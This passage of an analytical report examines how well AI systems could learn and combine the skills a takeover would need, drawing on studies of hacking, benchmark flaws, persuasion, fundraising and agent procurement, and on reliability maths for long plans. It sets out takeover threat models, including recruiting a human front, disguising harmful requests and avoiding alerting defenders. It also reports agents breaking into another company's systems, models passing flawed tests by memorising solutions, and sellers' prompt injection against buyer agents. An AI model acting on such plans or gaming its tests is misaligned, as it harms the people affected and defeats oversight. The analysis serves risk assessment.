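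OpenAI had already classified the weaker of the two models, GPT-6 Astra, as its first with "Critical" hacking ability. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published on 1 September, explains that a model reaches this level if it meets either of two conditions. The first is that, without human help, it can find unknown faults of every severity in many well-protected, important real-world systems and build working attacks on them. The second is that, given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-protected targets from beginning to end.

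OpenAI's published evidence bears mainly on the first condition. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn 41 known faults in a browser component into attacks. OpenAI suspected that the score was too high, because Astra might have learned about these faults in training. In one case, Astra failed to exploit the fault the testers had supplied and succeeded by recalling a different one. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 faults that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on this test. In separate expert-led assessments, Astra found previously unknown faults in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks.

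OpenAI judged its own model by its own standard, and it had a business reason to rate the model as powerful. It also had a reason not to, because the classification obliged it to strengthen its safeguards and restrict access to the model's most advanced hacking abilities. AISI's later result makes the classification more believable.

### When the checking program is wrong

All of this practice depends on tests that distinguish good work from bad, and in 2026 OpenAI found that two popular sets of coding tests often didn't. One of them, SWE-bench Verified, contains 500 problems that experts had already screened for quality. OpenAI picked out 138 that its model o3 hadn't consistently solved in 64 attempts, had at least six engineers review each one, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138. Some tests accepted only one way of writing the repair. One problem's tests rejected any solution that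 didn't contain a function with a particular name, which the problem description never mentioned. Other tests checked for features that nobody had asked the model to add.

That comes to about 82 problems, or 16% of the set. If a model could never pass any of them, it could score at most about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Models that seemed to be reaching the limit of their ability may instead have been approaching this maximum score.

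OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks in training, which could make their scores too high. Every leading model it examined could reproduce the original repair, or exact details of the problem, for at least some tasks. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible to solve from the description alone. Because unfair tests could lower a score and memorisation could raise it, nobody could work out a model's real ability from the score.

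OpenAI recommended a newer set, SWE-bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the 731 public tasks are broken. The best score had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. If only about 70% of the tasks were sound, a model that scored 80.3% must have passed many of the broken ones. Some of those had tests so incomplete that a partial fix could pass. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that Artificial Analysis, a firm that ranks models, had already dropped the test because some models passed by copying solutions from the projects' own records.

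Flaws like these would do more damage in training than in measurement. A model trained on tests that reject correct work would learn to guess what the tester had in mind, and one trained on tests that accept incomplete work would learn to stop early. Repeated training would strengthen these habits. Some of them might be useful to a hacker, since looking for a way past a checking program is similar to looking for a way past a security control. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on hacking tasks broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. But a model that had learned to satisfy faulty tests would be worse at software engineering than its scores implied.

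### What the practice leaves out

Developers keep most of their training tasks private, but the published tests and projects share some omissions. For example, people choose the goals for the model. Anthropic gives each new Claude model a program that trains a small AI and asks it to make the program run faster while still passing the same checks. Claude Opus 4 achieved a threefold speedup in May 2025, and Mythos Preview achieved a speedup of about 52 times in April 2026. A skilled human would need four to eight hours to achieve a fourfold speedup. In this kind of task, the model can measure every idea against a fixed target within minutes.

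Claude does less well when it has to decide what is worth trying. Anthropic took 129 moments when a researcher working with Claude had gone down an unhelpful path, and asked Mythos Preview what it would have done instead. Claude, again acting as the judge, preferred the model's suggestion 64% of the time. At another 127 moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the model's suggestion only about 20% of the time. Anthropic selected the moments by how well the researcher had done, so neither figure fairly compares the model with humans, but they suggest that the model still often fell short of a good human decision.

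The tasks also have a definite end. An attempt at SWE-bench is over when the tests have run, and an attempt at Zero Energy succeeds when the model gains control of the right machines. A real intruder would then have to keep that control and use it for something, perhaps for months, while the owner repaired faults and replaced equipment. Software engineering also continues after the tests pass, because the program has to keep working as its users and surroundings change. Because each task ends with a score, a model gets little practice in dealing with the consequences of its earlier work.

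The most important thing missing from the hacking practice is an opponent. Zero Energy had automatic protection on its machines, but no security staff and no AI to investigate and respond to alarms. Peter Haigh of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, which helped to review the network's design, warned that the result doesn't show that a model could evade a capable security team. Such a team could cut off a machine, change the passwords or let the intruder continue in order to learn what they wanted. A model that had practised only on passive networks might never have needed to consider whether its next experiment would reveal its presence.

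AISI plans to add active defences to its cyber ranges. A developer could do the same in training by having one model attack a network while another defends it, with a program scoring both. This would make hacking more like Go, in which a program improves by playing against itself. The attacker would learn to deal with the defender it trained against, but might still be unprepared for a human team that called the police or cut the building's power.

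## Practice in persuasion, fundraising and procurement

Persuasion, fundraising and procurement depend on how other people respond, so a model can't practise them as quickly as it practises repairing software. A software test can be reset and run again, but an investor who has said no can't be. The results may also take time to become clear. A donor may cancel after a month, and a buyer may not learn that a supplier was a bad choice until the goods fail to arrive. Luck also affects the results, since an argument that persuades one person may fail to persuade the next, so one success or failure is weak evidence of how good the argument was.

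### Substitutes for the real result

Developers can avoid these problems by training a model on something they can measure sooner. One established method uses human ratings. People read two replies to the same message and choose the better one. A program then uses many such choices to train a second model, called a reward model, which gives every reply a score. The usual formula is

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_A − s_B))

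where s_A and s_B are the scores of the two replies. Equal scores mean an even chance, and if A's score is higher by 1, people should choose A about 73% of the time. The developer then uses reinforcement learning to make the main model write replies that score highly. The reward model can score millions of replies that no person ever reads.

A developer can also have a model judge sales letters, using written instructions about what makes a good one. Or a model can play the customer, and the model in training earns a point whenever the customer agrees to buy.

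These methods are fast because they leave out the real result. People who rate a sales letter aren't spending their own money, and neither are simulated customers. A model might also learn phrases that work only on the simulation. Ordinary training on human ratings probably teaches some persuasion, because people tend to prefer clear, well-argued replies, but it gives a model little practice in getting anyone to act.

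Developers can sometimes train an AI on real results. If an AI writes ten thousand sales emails, for example, its developer could train it on the record of who bought something that week. *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor for the Knight First Amendment Institute, argues that mistakes in work such as booking travel or serving customers are expensive enough to make learning from real experience difficult. Organisations may also refuse to share sensitive records with AI companies, and societies restrict experiments on people. These obstacles are smallest for quick, cheap sales to strangers, so models are likely to get most of their real practice from them.

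### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared leading AI models with 295 human persuaders. The humans included ordinary people, the winners of an online persuasion tournament, debaters from world championships and professional canvassers. Between October 2025 and May 2026, 6,923 people took part in 18,978 text conversations. A program randomly assigned each participant to a human or an AI without telling them which.

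In the first three of the four studies, the persuader argued for a position on one of ten British policy questions, typically for about 14 minutes. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after. The researchers compared the change with that of a control group, who had chatted with an AI about a neutral topic.

In the first two studies, AI moved people's views an average of 13.9 points more than the neutral chat did. The debaters moved views 6.0 points less than the AI, although they had researched the issues in advance and could win a £1,000 bonus. In the third study, the canvassers, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers, moved views 5.9 points less than the AI. No individual human did better than the AI average.

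The human experts had plenty of experience but little feedback on this task. Before the first study, the debaters held about five practice conversations each, without learning how persuasive they had been. Hackenburg and colleagues later gave debaters a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, review their past results and see what the AI would have written at important moments. The coached debaters were still 4.1 points behind the AI.

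The researchers also tested an AI restricted to roughly the debaters' speed and message length, and it did no better than the coached debaters. Without the restriction, the AI sent an average of 294 words in under a second, while the debaters sent 54 words after a minute and a half. The restriction cut the number of checkable factual claims in a conversation from about 37 to about 12. Across 13 groups of conversations, the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. Extra claims may help because people add up the arguments, or because a longer list is more likely to contain the one argument that moves them, but the correlation can't show why.

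If this explanation is right, the AI led mostly because it could write quickly, which needs no practice in persuasion. Hackenburg and colleagues also used models that developers had already released and instructed them to persuade by giving information, so the study is evidence of models being used to persuade rather than trained to do so. However, the researchers withheld most of the transcripts partly because someone could use them, together with the results, to train a more persuasive model.

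Their data also show how substitute scores could mislead a developer. Participants' sense that their partner had lied was almost unrelated to how many of the partner's claims were false. People also felt they had learned a lot just as often from false claims as from true ones. Training a model on such ratings would therefore do little to reward accuracy.

Scores taken immediately after a conversation also overstate the lasting effect. In September 2026, the researchers questioned 2,782 participants from the first three studies again, typically ten months after their conversations. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the humans' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4, which was too small to distinguish from zero. A developer who trained on the immediate score would be rewarding an effect almost seven times as large as the one that lasted. To train on the lasting effect,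 the developer would have to wait most of a year for the measurement.

Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that effects also faded in earlier election experiments. After a month, about half of the effect remained in Britain and a third in the United States. In Canada and Poland, roughly one participant in ten changed how they said they would vote. These participants knew they were talking to an AI, so knowing this evidently doesn't make people immune to persuasion.

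### Whether humans were already near the limit

Narayanan and Kapoor predicted that AI would not "meaningfully outperform trained humans" at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They thought chance plays a large part in whether persuasion works and that skilled humans already do about as well as anyone could. *AI is not normal technology*, a critical essay posted on the forum LessWrong, lists this among predictions that have been falsified or soon will be.

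Strictly speaking, the prediction hasn't been disproved, because people give up nothing by agreeing with a stranger about government policy. Narayanan and Kapoor had already made this point about an earlier test, in which models tried to persuade people to donate a £20 bonus to charity. People often give to charity voluntarily, so success in that test doesn't show that an AI could talk someone into doing something dangerous.

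The reasoning behind the prediction has held up less well. If trained humans were close to the limit of persuasion, an AI shouldn't have been able to beat champion debaters by six points. Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that human slowness matters in few real-world tasks, but persuasion by text now seems to be one where it does.

Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that slow typing is a trivial handicap. Their essay leaves open how much allowance to make for minor human limitations such as impatience. The experiment also blocked pasting to stop people from using AI, and a team allowed to paste prepared paragraphs might have kept up better. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they explain that their thesis is a causal account of how AI affects society and doesn't depend on any specific impact. Their confidence that people can control advanced AI is more open to challenge, because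 they expect control to be easier if fears of superhuman persuasion prove unfounded.

A takeover might not require much difficult persuasion. Someone paid to rent a server for a stranger may see nothing wrong with it. An AI could make many harmful requests look attractive by offering money or hiding its purpose. Other steps would be harder to disguise, such as asking a minister to give up authority or a guard to ignore an alarm, and the experiments don't indicate how well an AI would do at those.

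The experiments may also be a poor guide to ordinary persuasion. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, argues that every political campaign and intelligence agency can now use these models, so superhuman persuasion should be having visible effects, yet there is no evidence of any. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, likewise expects real influence to be harder to achieve than persuasion in an experiment. The lack of visible effects is only weak evidence of failure, because a successful covert campaign might look like an ordinary shift in opinion. But there are good reasons to expect AI to have less influence outside experiments. Hackenburg and colleagues paid their participants to sit through the conversation, and few people would discuss politics with a stranger for 14 minutes unpaid. They also point out that a message's reach can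 matter more than its persuasiveness, and that online platforms increasingly check who their users are.

### Asking for money

In their fourth study, Hackenburg and colleagues measured donations. They worked with AppcoUK, a fundraising firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity Save the Children from 22,583 donors between 2016 and 2023. Eighteen of its canvassers competed against Claude Opus 4.6, which had instructions to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After a conversation that typically lasted ten minutes, each participant could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity.

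People who had talked to the AI gave an average of 21.3 pence more than the control group, and those who had talked to a canvasser gave 6.6 pence more. This made the AI more than three times as effective, although the June version of the paper put the ratio at nearly three. The ratio is uncertain because the canvassers' true effect could plausibly lie between 1.5 and 11.6 pence. The 14.7 pence gap between the AI and the canvassers is more certain. Most of that gap came from larger gifts, since the AI raised the share of people who gave anything by only six percentage points more than the canvassers did.

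Participants also rated how much their partner had used each of seven tactics, such as stirring their emotions or getting them to plan the donation. The AI scored higher than the canvassers on all seven, even though its instructions covered only one. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people who felt convinced may have rated every tactic higher. A developer who used such ratings for training couldn't tell which tactic had raised the money.

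Training on actual donations would avoid that problem but would be slow. The published margins of error imply that donations varied by roughly 40 pence from person to person, so a developer would need about 12,000 conversations with each of two versions of a model to detect a one-penny difference in the average donation. Those conversations would take about 4,000 hours of people's time and cost nearly £50,000 at the £12 an hour that participants earned. Reinforcement learning can use results that are too noisy to show which version is better, but it would still need a great many of them.

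The sums were also small, and the researchers had given participants the money a few minutes earlier. AppcoUK's real donors had given about £36.50 each on average. An AI that gained 21 pence per conversation would need 4.7 million conversations to raise £1 million. It could hold them all at once, but it would first have to find millions of people willing to talk.

AI Village is a public experiment in which anyone can watch several AI agents use computers and talk to one another. In its first project, in 2025, four agents spent about two hours a day for 30 days raising money for charity, and had to find their own donors (Tekofsky, *Season 1 Recap*). They chose the charities, set up a donation page, opened a Twitter account and sent a press release. They raised $1,481 for Helen Keller International and $503 for the Malaria Consortium. Spectators could talk to the agents throughout, so some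 donors may have been more interested in the experiment than in the charities.

The agents spent much of their time writing documents and progress reports until the organisers urged them to do something else. One failure resembles the backflip problem on a small scale. Claude 3.7 Sonnet knew the textbook advice that thanking donors makes them more likely to give again, but it didn't check whether it could follow that advice. It drafted a thank-you email and made up an address, and a human had to point out that the address wasn't real.

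Newer agents tried again in April 2026 and raised $510 from 17 donors, according to AI Digest (2026), which runs the project. Their target on the AI Village donation page was $5,000. One of the agents, Gemini 3.1 Pro, explained in *$320 Raised for MSF! An Update from the AI Village* that the organisers had forbidden them to contact people who hadn't asked to hear from them. The novelty had probably worn off too, so the lower total doesn't show that the newer models were worse at fundraising. The work itself didn't train the models in either year, and in 2025 the organisers improved the team by replacing weaker models with stronger ones.

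Raising money from investors is different from asking for donations. Investors expect a profit, so they examine the accounts, speak to customers and demand legal rights over the business. A foundation that funds a project over several years will compare each report with the promises in the last one. An AI may well write a better opening letter than a human, but the letter only leads to a first meeting. Neither the donation study nor AI Village tested anything beyond this first step.

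### Buying from other agents

Procurement is the easiest of the three skills to score, once somebody has decided exactly what to buy. *Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulated market, built at Microsoft, in which AI agents bought from other AI agents. The larger version had 100 customers and 300 businesses, which were either Mexican restaurants or building contractors. Each customer wanted certain items and one or two extras, such as outdoor seating. The customer's agent had to search for businesses, question their agents, receive offers and pay for one.

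The score for a purchase was

U = V × F − P

V is what the order is worth to the customer, which the researchers set at twice its average price. F is 1 if the purchase meets every requirement and 0 if it misses any, and P is the price. If the items usually cost $20, V is $40. An agent that meets every requirement for $18 scores 22. One that pays $12 at a restaurant without the required outdoor seating scores −12, because the customer has paid for something they can't use.

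When Bansal and colleagues gave each agent the three best matches for its request, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash came close to the best possible total. When the agents had to search for themselves, the leading commercial models did worse, but still better than choosing at random among the businesses that sold the right items or taking the cheapest without asking about extras.

The total score fell as the number of search results rose from three to a hundred, by 4.3% for GPT-4o, 44% for GPT-5 and 65.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. GPT-5 ran with minimal reasoning, so its full ability may be greater. Most models contacted only a few businesses, however many they found.

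The agents also tended to accept the first offer they received. Depending on the model and the market, they chose it 60% to 100% of the time and hardly ever chose the third offer. A seller could therefore gain more by answering quickly than by lowering its price. Telling the agents to wait for several offers might correct the habit, but someone has to notice it first, and a customer who gets a satisfactory meal won't know that a cheaper offer arrived a second later.

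Some sellers tried to manipulate the buyers by inventing awards and satisfied customers, warning of food poisoning at rival restaurants, or hiding commands in text that an AI would read (prompt injection). One command told buyers' agents always to choose a particular restaurant. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost all of these attempts. GPT-4o and two smaller models often sent all their payments to the seller that had planted the commands, and Gemini 2.5 Flash was vulnerable to the more aggressive version of prompt injection. These models are about a year old or more. Their successors may be harder to fool, but the sellers' methods will improve too.

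Bansal and colleagues tested existing models and didn't train any. But a program calculates the score, so a developer could use a market like this for reinforcement learning and run as many purchases as it could afford. The model would be practising with simulated sellers. Each restaurant had a fixed menu, and none remembered a customer or changed its behaviour after a bad deal. A model might become excellent at buying from other language models and still overpay a human wholesaler who could tell that it was in a hurry.

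### Dealing with the same people again

Most of these encounters were between strangers who would not deal with each other again. When a persuader makes 37 claims in 14 minutes, the false ones will probably go unchallenged because the listener has no time to check them, but someone who hears from the same persuader every week does. Humans may also have an advantage that the experiments didn't test, since Hackenburg and colleagues note that messages between friends can be unusually effective. They don't know whether repeated conversations with an AI would strengthen or weaken its influence.

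About four and a half months after the conversations in the donation study, the researchers gave the participants another £1 and asked how much they would donate. Neither the AI nor the canvassers had any detectable effect on the answer. A charity would have kept in touch with the participants in the meantime, but nobody did, so the result suggests only that one conversation doesn't create a loyal donor, not that an AI would be bad at keeping one. Agents that run small shops deal with the same suppliers for weeks, but businesses build up trust over years.

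Reputation is hard to practise for a similar reason, and an AI may have trouble acquiring one. In AI Village, the model o1 tried to build a reputation on the discussion site Reddit by posting useful comments, so that it could later publicise the fundraiser there. Reddit suspended the account because it belonged to a bot. Tekofsky also reports that the Claude models refused to tick a box declaring "I am not a robot".

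In the simulated market, an agent could register with a name and a short description, and its payments always went through. A real supplier of expensive equipment would want to know which company was buying, who had authority to sign for it and whether it had paid its other suppliers. A bank would ask for a director's passport. Better arguments don't help much with these questions, because the answers are in official records.

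An AI could meet these requirements by recruiting a person with a clean record to open the accounts and sign the contracts. That person would then legally control the money and the equipment. They could keep both, or go to the police once they understood what they had signed. The AI would have to keep them cooperating for months or years, even as they grew more suspicious and perhaps even if cooperating was against their interests.

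## Calculating success on the whole from success on the parts

Suppose a plan needed five subskills, such as hacking, persuasion, fundraising, procurement and software engineering, and an AI system succeeded at each 90% of the time in separate tests. The whole plan's chance of success also depends on how often the failures would coincide, which those tests didn't measure. The numbers in this example and the later ones are illustrative, because nobody knows the real success rates for the parts of a takeover.

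Suppose a takeover plan requires an AI to succeed at five skills, and it has a 90% chance of succeeding at each. If failing at one skill doesn't change the chance of failing at another, the chances multiply, and the plan succeeds with probability 0.9⁵, or about 59%.

Without that assumption, the answer could be anything from 50% to 90%. In 100 attempts, each skill would fail 10 times. If all the failures fell in the same 10 attempts, the other 90 would succeed. If no two failures ever fell in the same attempt, they would spoil 50 attempts and leave 50. In general, for n parts that succeed with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

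p₁ + p₂ + … + pₙ − (n − 1) ≤ P(all succeed) ≤ the smallest pᵢ

and if the left-hand side is negative, the minimum is zero. The range is much wider for weaker skills. Five skills at 60% each could combine to give anything from 0% to 60%, with 8% if the failures are independent.

These limits help in interpreting a composition gap. If the five-skill plan succeeded 55% of the time, four points below the 59% prediction, the failures could have coincided less often than they would by chance, so the gap wouldn't show that combining the skills was difficult. If the plan succeeded only 40% of the time, no pattern of coincidence could explain the gap. Either some skill must have worked less well within the plan than in its own test, or the plan needed something that no test covered, such as passing results correctly from one part to the next.

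### Why one model's failures may coincide

A single model would use the same parameters for all five skills, so one weakness could impair several of them. For example, a model that loses track of its instructions in long documents will do so in both contracts and code. Suppose a model succeeds at each skill 98% of the time in plans it understands well and 82% of the time in plans it understands badly, and that the two kinds of plan are equally common. Its average for each skill is still 90%, but it succeeds at all five in about 64% of plans, compared with 59% if success at each skill were independent of the others.

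For given scores on the parts, success on the whole is more likely when failures have a common cause, because they tend to happen in the same attempts. A common cause also makes mistakes harder to catch, since a second copy of the model checking the first one's work may have the same weakness. Failures can instead be spread across different attempts. If the system has a fixed budget, for example, the money it spends on hacking isn't available for recruiting people.

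The evidence is better for repeated attempts at one task than for different skills. METR has each AI attempt each of its software tasks several times. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) calculated that if the attempts were independent, the AI would always succeed or always fail in about 60% of these sets of attempts. The actual figure was 83%. An AI that fails a task once is therefore more likely to fail it again than its average success rate would suggest, so it gains less from retrying.

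### Steps in a row

The chance that a long plan succeeds is the product of many probabilities, one for each step. If a plan has 50 steps and each succeeds 99% of the time, independently of the others, the whole plan succeeds about 61% of the time. At 95% a step, it succeeds about 8% of the time. For the plan to have a 90% chance of success, each step would need to succeed about 99.8% of the time.

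This calculation assumes that one failure ruins everything, whereas a competent person notices many mistakes and corrects them. Suppose the system notices 80% of its failures, these do no harm, and it retries the step once with the same 95% chance of success. A step then succeeds with probability

0.95 + 0.05 × 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.988

and the plan succeeds about 55% of the time. The table shows how much that improvement depends on the assumptions.

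| Assumption about a 95% step | Success per step | Success over 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| No retries | 95% | 8% |
| 80% of failures are noticed, harmless and retried once | 98.8% | 55% |
| The same, but a retry works only half the time | 97% | 22% |
| All failures are noticed, harmless and retried once | 99.75% | 88% |
| 60% of failures are noticed, harmless and retried once; another 20% alert opponents and end the plan | 97.85% | 34% |

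Noticing mistakes matters more here than retrying repeatedly. If the system still missed a fifth of its failures, unlimited retries would raise the plan's chance of success only from 55% to 59%, because the missed failures would still ruin the plan. If retries work only half the time, perhaps because the system repeats its mistake, most of the benefit of retrying disappears.

Alerting opponents does the most damage at difficult steps. Suppose a step works only 10% of the time. If failures are harmless and each try is independent, 22 tries give a 90% chance of success. Now suppose each failure has a 20% chance of alerting opponents, who then stop the plan. If p is the chance that a try succeeds and d the chance that a failure raises the alarm, a system that keeps trying until it succeeds or is stopped will succeed with probability

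p / (p + (1 − p) × d)

which is about 36% in this case. For a step that works 95% of the time, the same formula gives 99%. A backflip step, which has to be learned by trying, is therefore where a system most needs to retry and can least afford to.

Having several plans would help if they failed for different reasons. Three independent plans, each with a 30% chance of success, would give a 66% chance that at least one worked. But if the same model carried out all three, it might make the same mistake in each, and one alarm could lead defenders to block all three.

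### The O-ring model

Economists have studied this kind of multiplication in ordinary production. In *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development* (1993), the economist Michael Kremer describes work in which a mistake in any task can destroy most of the product's value. The name refers to the rubber seals, called O-rings, whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. If each of n tasks has one worker, and the firm's buildings and machinery stay the same, expected output is proportional to

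n × q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ

where each q is the share of the product's value that remains, on average, after one worker's mistakes.

In this model, improving one skill raises the chance of success on the whole by more when the other skills are already good. Suppose an AI raises its hacking success from 90% to 99%. If its other four skills each succeed 90% of the time, its overall chance of success rises by about six percentage points. If they each succeed 50% of the time, it rises by only about half a point. An AI with four skills at 99% and one at 20% would succeed less than a fifth of the time, and further progress in the strong skills would hardly change that. Once the weak skill improved, the overall chance could rise very quickly.

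Kremer also assumes that a firm can't replace one skilled worker with several unskilled ones doing the same task. Similarly, the several hundred million AI copies that Karnofsky pictures can do more work, but they can't make up for a skill that none of them has. They could do better than Kremer's model implies at tasks where a computer can pick out the best of a thousand attempts, as in much of programming. That wouldn't work for a secret approach to a government minister, because the failed attempts couldn't be undone.

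### Ord's constant failure rate

The philosopher Toby Ord applied similar reasoning to AI agents. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of a task, with the minutes measured by how long a human would need. A task's chance of success then halves with every fixed increase in length, much as half the atoms in a radioactive sample decay in every half-life. If T₅₀ is the agent's 50% time horizon, then

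P(success on a task of length t) = (1/2)^(t / T₅₀)

Doubling a task's length squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work therefore has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's.

Ord's explanation was that a long task consists of many subtasks, and failing any one of them ruins the whole. In his model, a 60-minute task is equivalent to six 10-minute tasks, so the chance of completing the whole is the product of the chances of completing the parts, with no further composition gap. If the model was right, he argued, it would also suggest that agents weren't very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

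Under the formula, the 80% time horizon should be ln 0.8 / ln 0.5, or about 0.32, times the 50% horizon. For Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model at the time, METR had estimated an 80% horizon of 15 minutes and a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, a ratio of 0.25. Ord considered this close enough to the predicted 0.32, given how uncertain the estimates were.

The model fitted humans less well. About half of METR's human testers succeeded at tasks of an hour and a half. A constant failure rate would therefore mean about 6% success at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting mistakes. He also pointed out that combining people of different abilities could produce the same pattern, because the most able people would account for most of the successes on long tasks.

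Later models departed further from the prediction. METR (2026) estimated that Claude Opus 4.5 had a 50% horizon of 289 minutes on the older version of its tasks. Ord's formula implies an 80% horizon of 93 minutes, but METR's estimate was 27 minutes, or 0.09 of the 50% horizon. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours. METR warns in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Blockchain.News' *Claude Mythos hits 3-hour METR horizon* gives the model's 80% horizon as 3 hours 6 minutes, which is at most 0.19 of its 50% horizon.

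By February 2026, Ord had changed his mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, he accepted a new analysis that allowed the failure rate to change during a task. It used the formula

P(success) = exp(−(t / λ)^k)

in which λ sets the timescale. When k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and when k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. The estimates of k were below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, which implies an 80% horizon about 0.15 times the 50% horizon. For humans, k was about 0.37. Ord was still puzzled by Claude Opus 4.5, because its k was similar to that of other models despite the unusually wide gap between its two horizons.

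### Failures concentrated in certain tasks

A falling failure rate would help an AI complete a long plan, since the further it got, the less likely it would be to fail at the next step. But the same low ratios can arise if some tasks are much harder for the AI than others of the same length, a possibility Ord mentioned in a footnote to his original paper.

Suppose the failure rate is constant within every task, but half the tasks are easy, with a half-life of ten hours, and half are hard, with a half-life of 30 minutes. Averaged over the tasks, success falls to 80% at about 20 minutes and to 50% at about 97 minutes, a ratio of 0.21. The hard tasks cause most of the early failures, and most of the successes on long tasks come from the easy kind, so an analyst who saw only the average would wrongly think that the AI became more reliable as it worked.

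METR's results for GPT-5 roughly fit this pattern. On tasks that took humans between 90 minutes and three hours, close to its 50% horizon, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance at every task, six attempts would all have had the same result on only about 3% of them.

*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) proved that an average curve of this kind can't show that failure rates fall within tasks, however accurate the curve is. Repeated attempts can provide better evidence. If the failure rate is constant, succeeding twice at a one-hour task should be as likely as succeeding once at a two-hour task, even when tasks differ in difficulty. Zhao found that, for a typical model in METR's newer data, succeeding twice at a one-hour task was about as likely as succeeding once at a 95-minute task.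 Doubling the task's length therefore lowered the chance of success more than requiring a second success did.

Zhao found no clear evidence of a falling failure rate in any model. For the five strongest models in METR's older data, he could reject both a falling and a constant rate in favour of a rising one, but only under assumptions he couldn't check with the data, such as that difficulty relative to length is the same for short and long tasks. In the newer data, the result for the strongest models disappeared when he used only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. Even if the result is right, it may be because mistakes accumulate during a task or because longer tasks are disproportionately difficult from the start. To tell these apart, researchers would have to stop the same task at several different lengths.

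A takeover plan's chance of success depends heavily on which steps the AI tends to fail at. If failures are scattered at random, a plan with fewer steps is always more likely to succeed. If the AI nearly always fails at certain kinds of step, a long plan that avoids them may be more likely to succeed than a short one that includes one. But the AI might discover which kinds those are only by failing at them.

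### How far to trust the ratio

METR doesn't measure the 50% and 80% horizons separately. It fits one curve to each model's results and reads both from it. If h is the 50% horizon and β is the steepness of the curve,

80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)

so the ratio depends only on β. A β of 1 gives 0.25, and Claude Opus 4.5's ratio of 0.09 corresponds to a β of about 0.58. METR could reasonably have chosen a different kind of curve, and for Claude Opus 4.6 the reasonable choices give 80% horizons that differ by a factor of about two.

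The fitted curve is also very sensitive to occasional failures on tasks that should be easy. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) replaced all of Claude Opus 4.6's failures on tasks shorter than 15 minutes with successes. Although the altered results were strictly better, the 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, while the 80% horizon nearly doubled to over two hours. The ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.2, even though the results on longer tasks had not changed. A low ratio may therefore reflect occasional mistakes on short tasks as much as the way failures build up in long ones.

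A few long tasks can also have a large effect on the horizon estimate. According to *How to game the METR plot*, Claude 3.7 Sonnet succeeded at almost 60% of tasks lasting one to two hours but at none lasting two to four. The curve smoothed out this drop and gave a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so the ratio that Ord found encouraging was partly a product of the smoothing. For Claude Opus 4.5, METR's 95% confidence interval for the 50% horizon ran from 1 hour 49 minutes to 20 hours 25 minutes.

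Errors in the human times also lower the ratio. METR's rough correction for them gives Claude Opus 4.6 horizons of 7 hours 38 minutes and 1 hour 16 minutes. The resulting ratio of 0.17 is still well below Ord's 0.32, though METR stresses that the correction is very uncertain. Even without these errors, human time may not measure difficulty consistently. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks taking humans from 2 to 30 minutes were about equally difficult for AIs, which would be surprising if a longer task were just a longer chain of similar subtasks.

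The tasks do involve some composition. METR's typical long task resembles debugging a complicated system, in which each repair reveals a new problem that makes sense only to someone who remembers the earlier ones. METR doesn't count a thousand separate one-hour problems as a thousand-hour task. But nearly all of this composition is within technical work. A computer could score the tasks in METR's original set, and none included other agents, so even a perfect curve wouldn't show how well an AI could combine programming with persuasion.

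### A bottleneck in software production

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured how much of an improvement in one part of a process reaches the final product. They followed more than 100,000 software developers on GitHub and compared those who took up AI tools with similar developers. Coding activity, measured by the number of changes developers saved, rose by 40% with tools that complete lines of code. The total increase reached 140% when developers added agents that work alongside a person, and 180% when they added agents that work independently.

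That is nearly three times as much coding activity, but MIT Sloan reports that the number of projects rose by only 50% and the number of releases by 30%. The researchers also found moderately more new apps in four app marketplaces, but no increase in total use.

Demirer and colleagues explain this by human bottlenecks. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI and human effort is 0.25. This number describes how easily more of one input can make up for a shortage of another, and 0 would mean that it can't do so at all. In a standard formula that gives the two inputs equal weight,

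output = (½ × AI⁻³ + ½ × human⁻³)^(−1/3)

where the exponents follow from the 0.25. Both inputs start at 1. If the AI input rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by about 24%, and even an unlimited amount of AI would raise it by only 26%. The equal weights are an assumption made for illustration, but the result is close to the 30% that the researchers observed.

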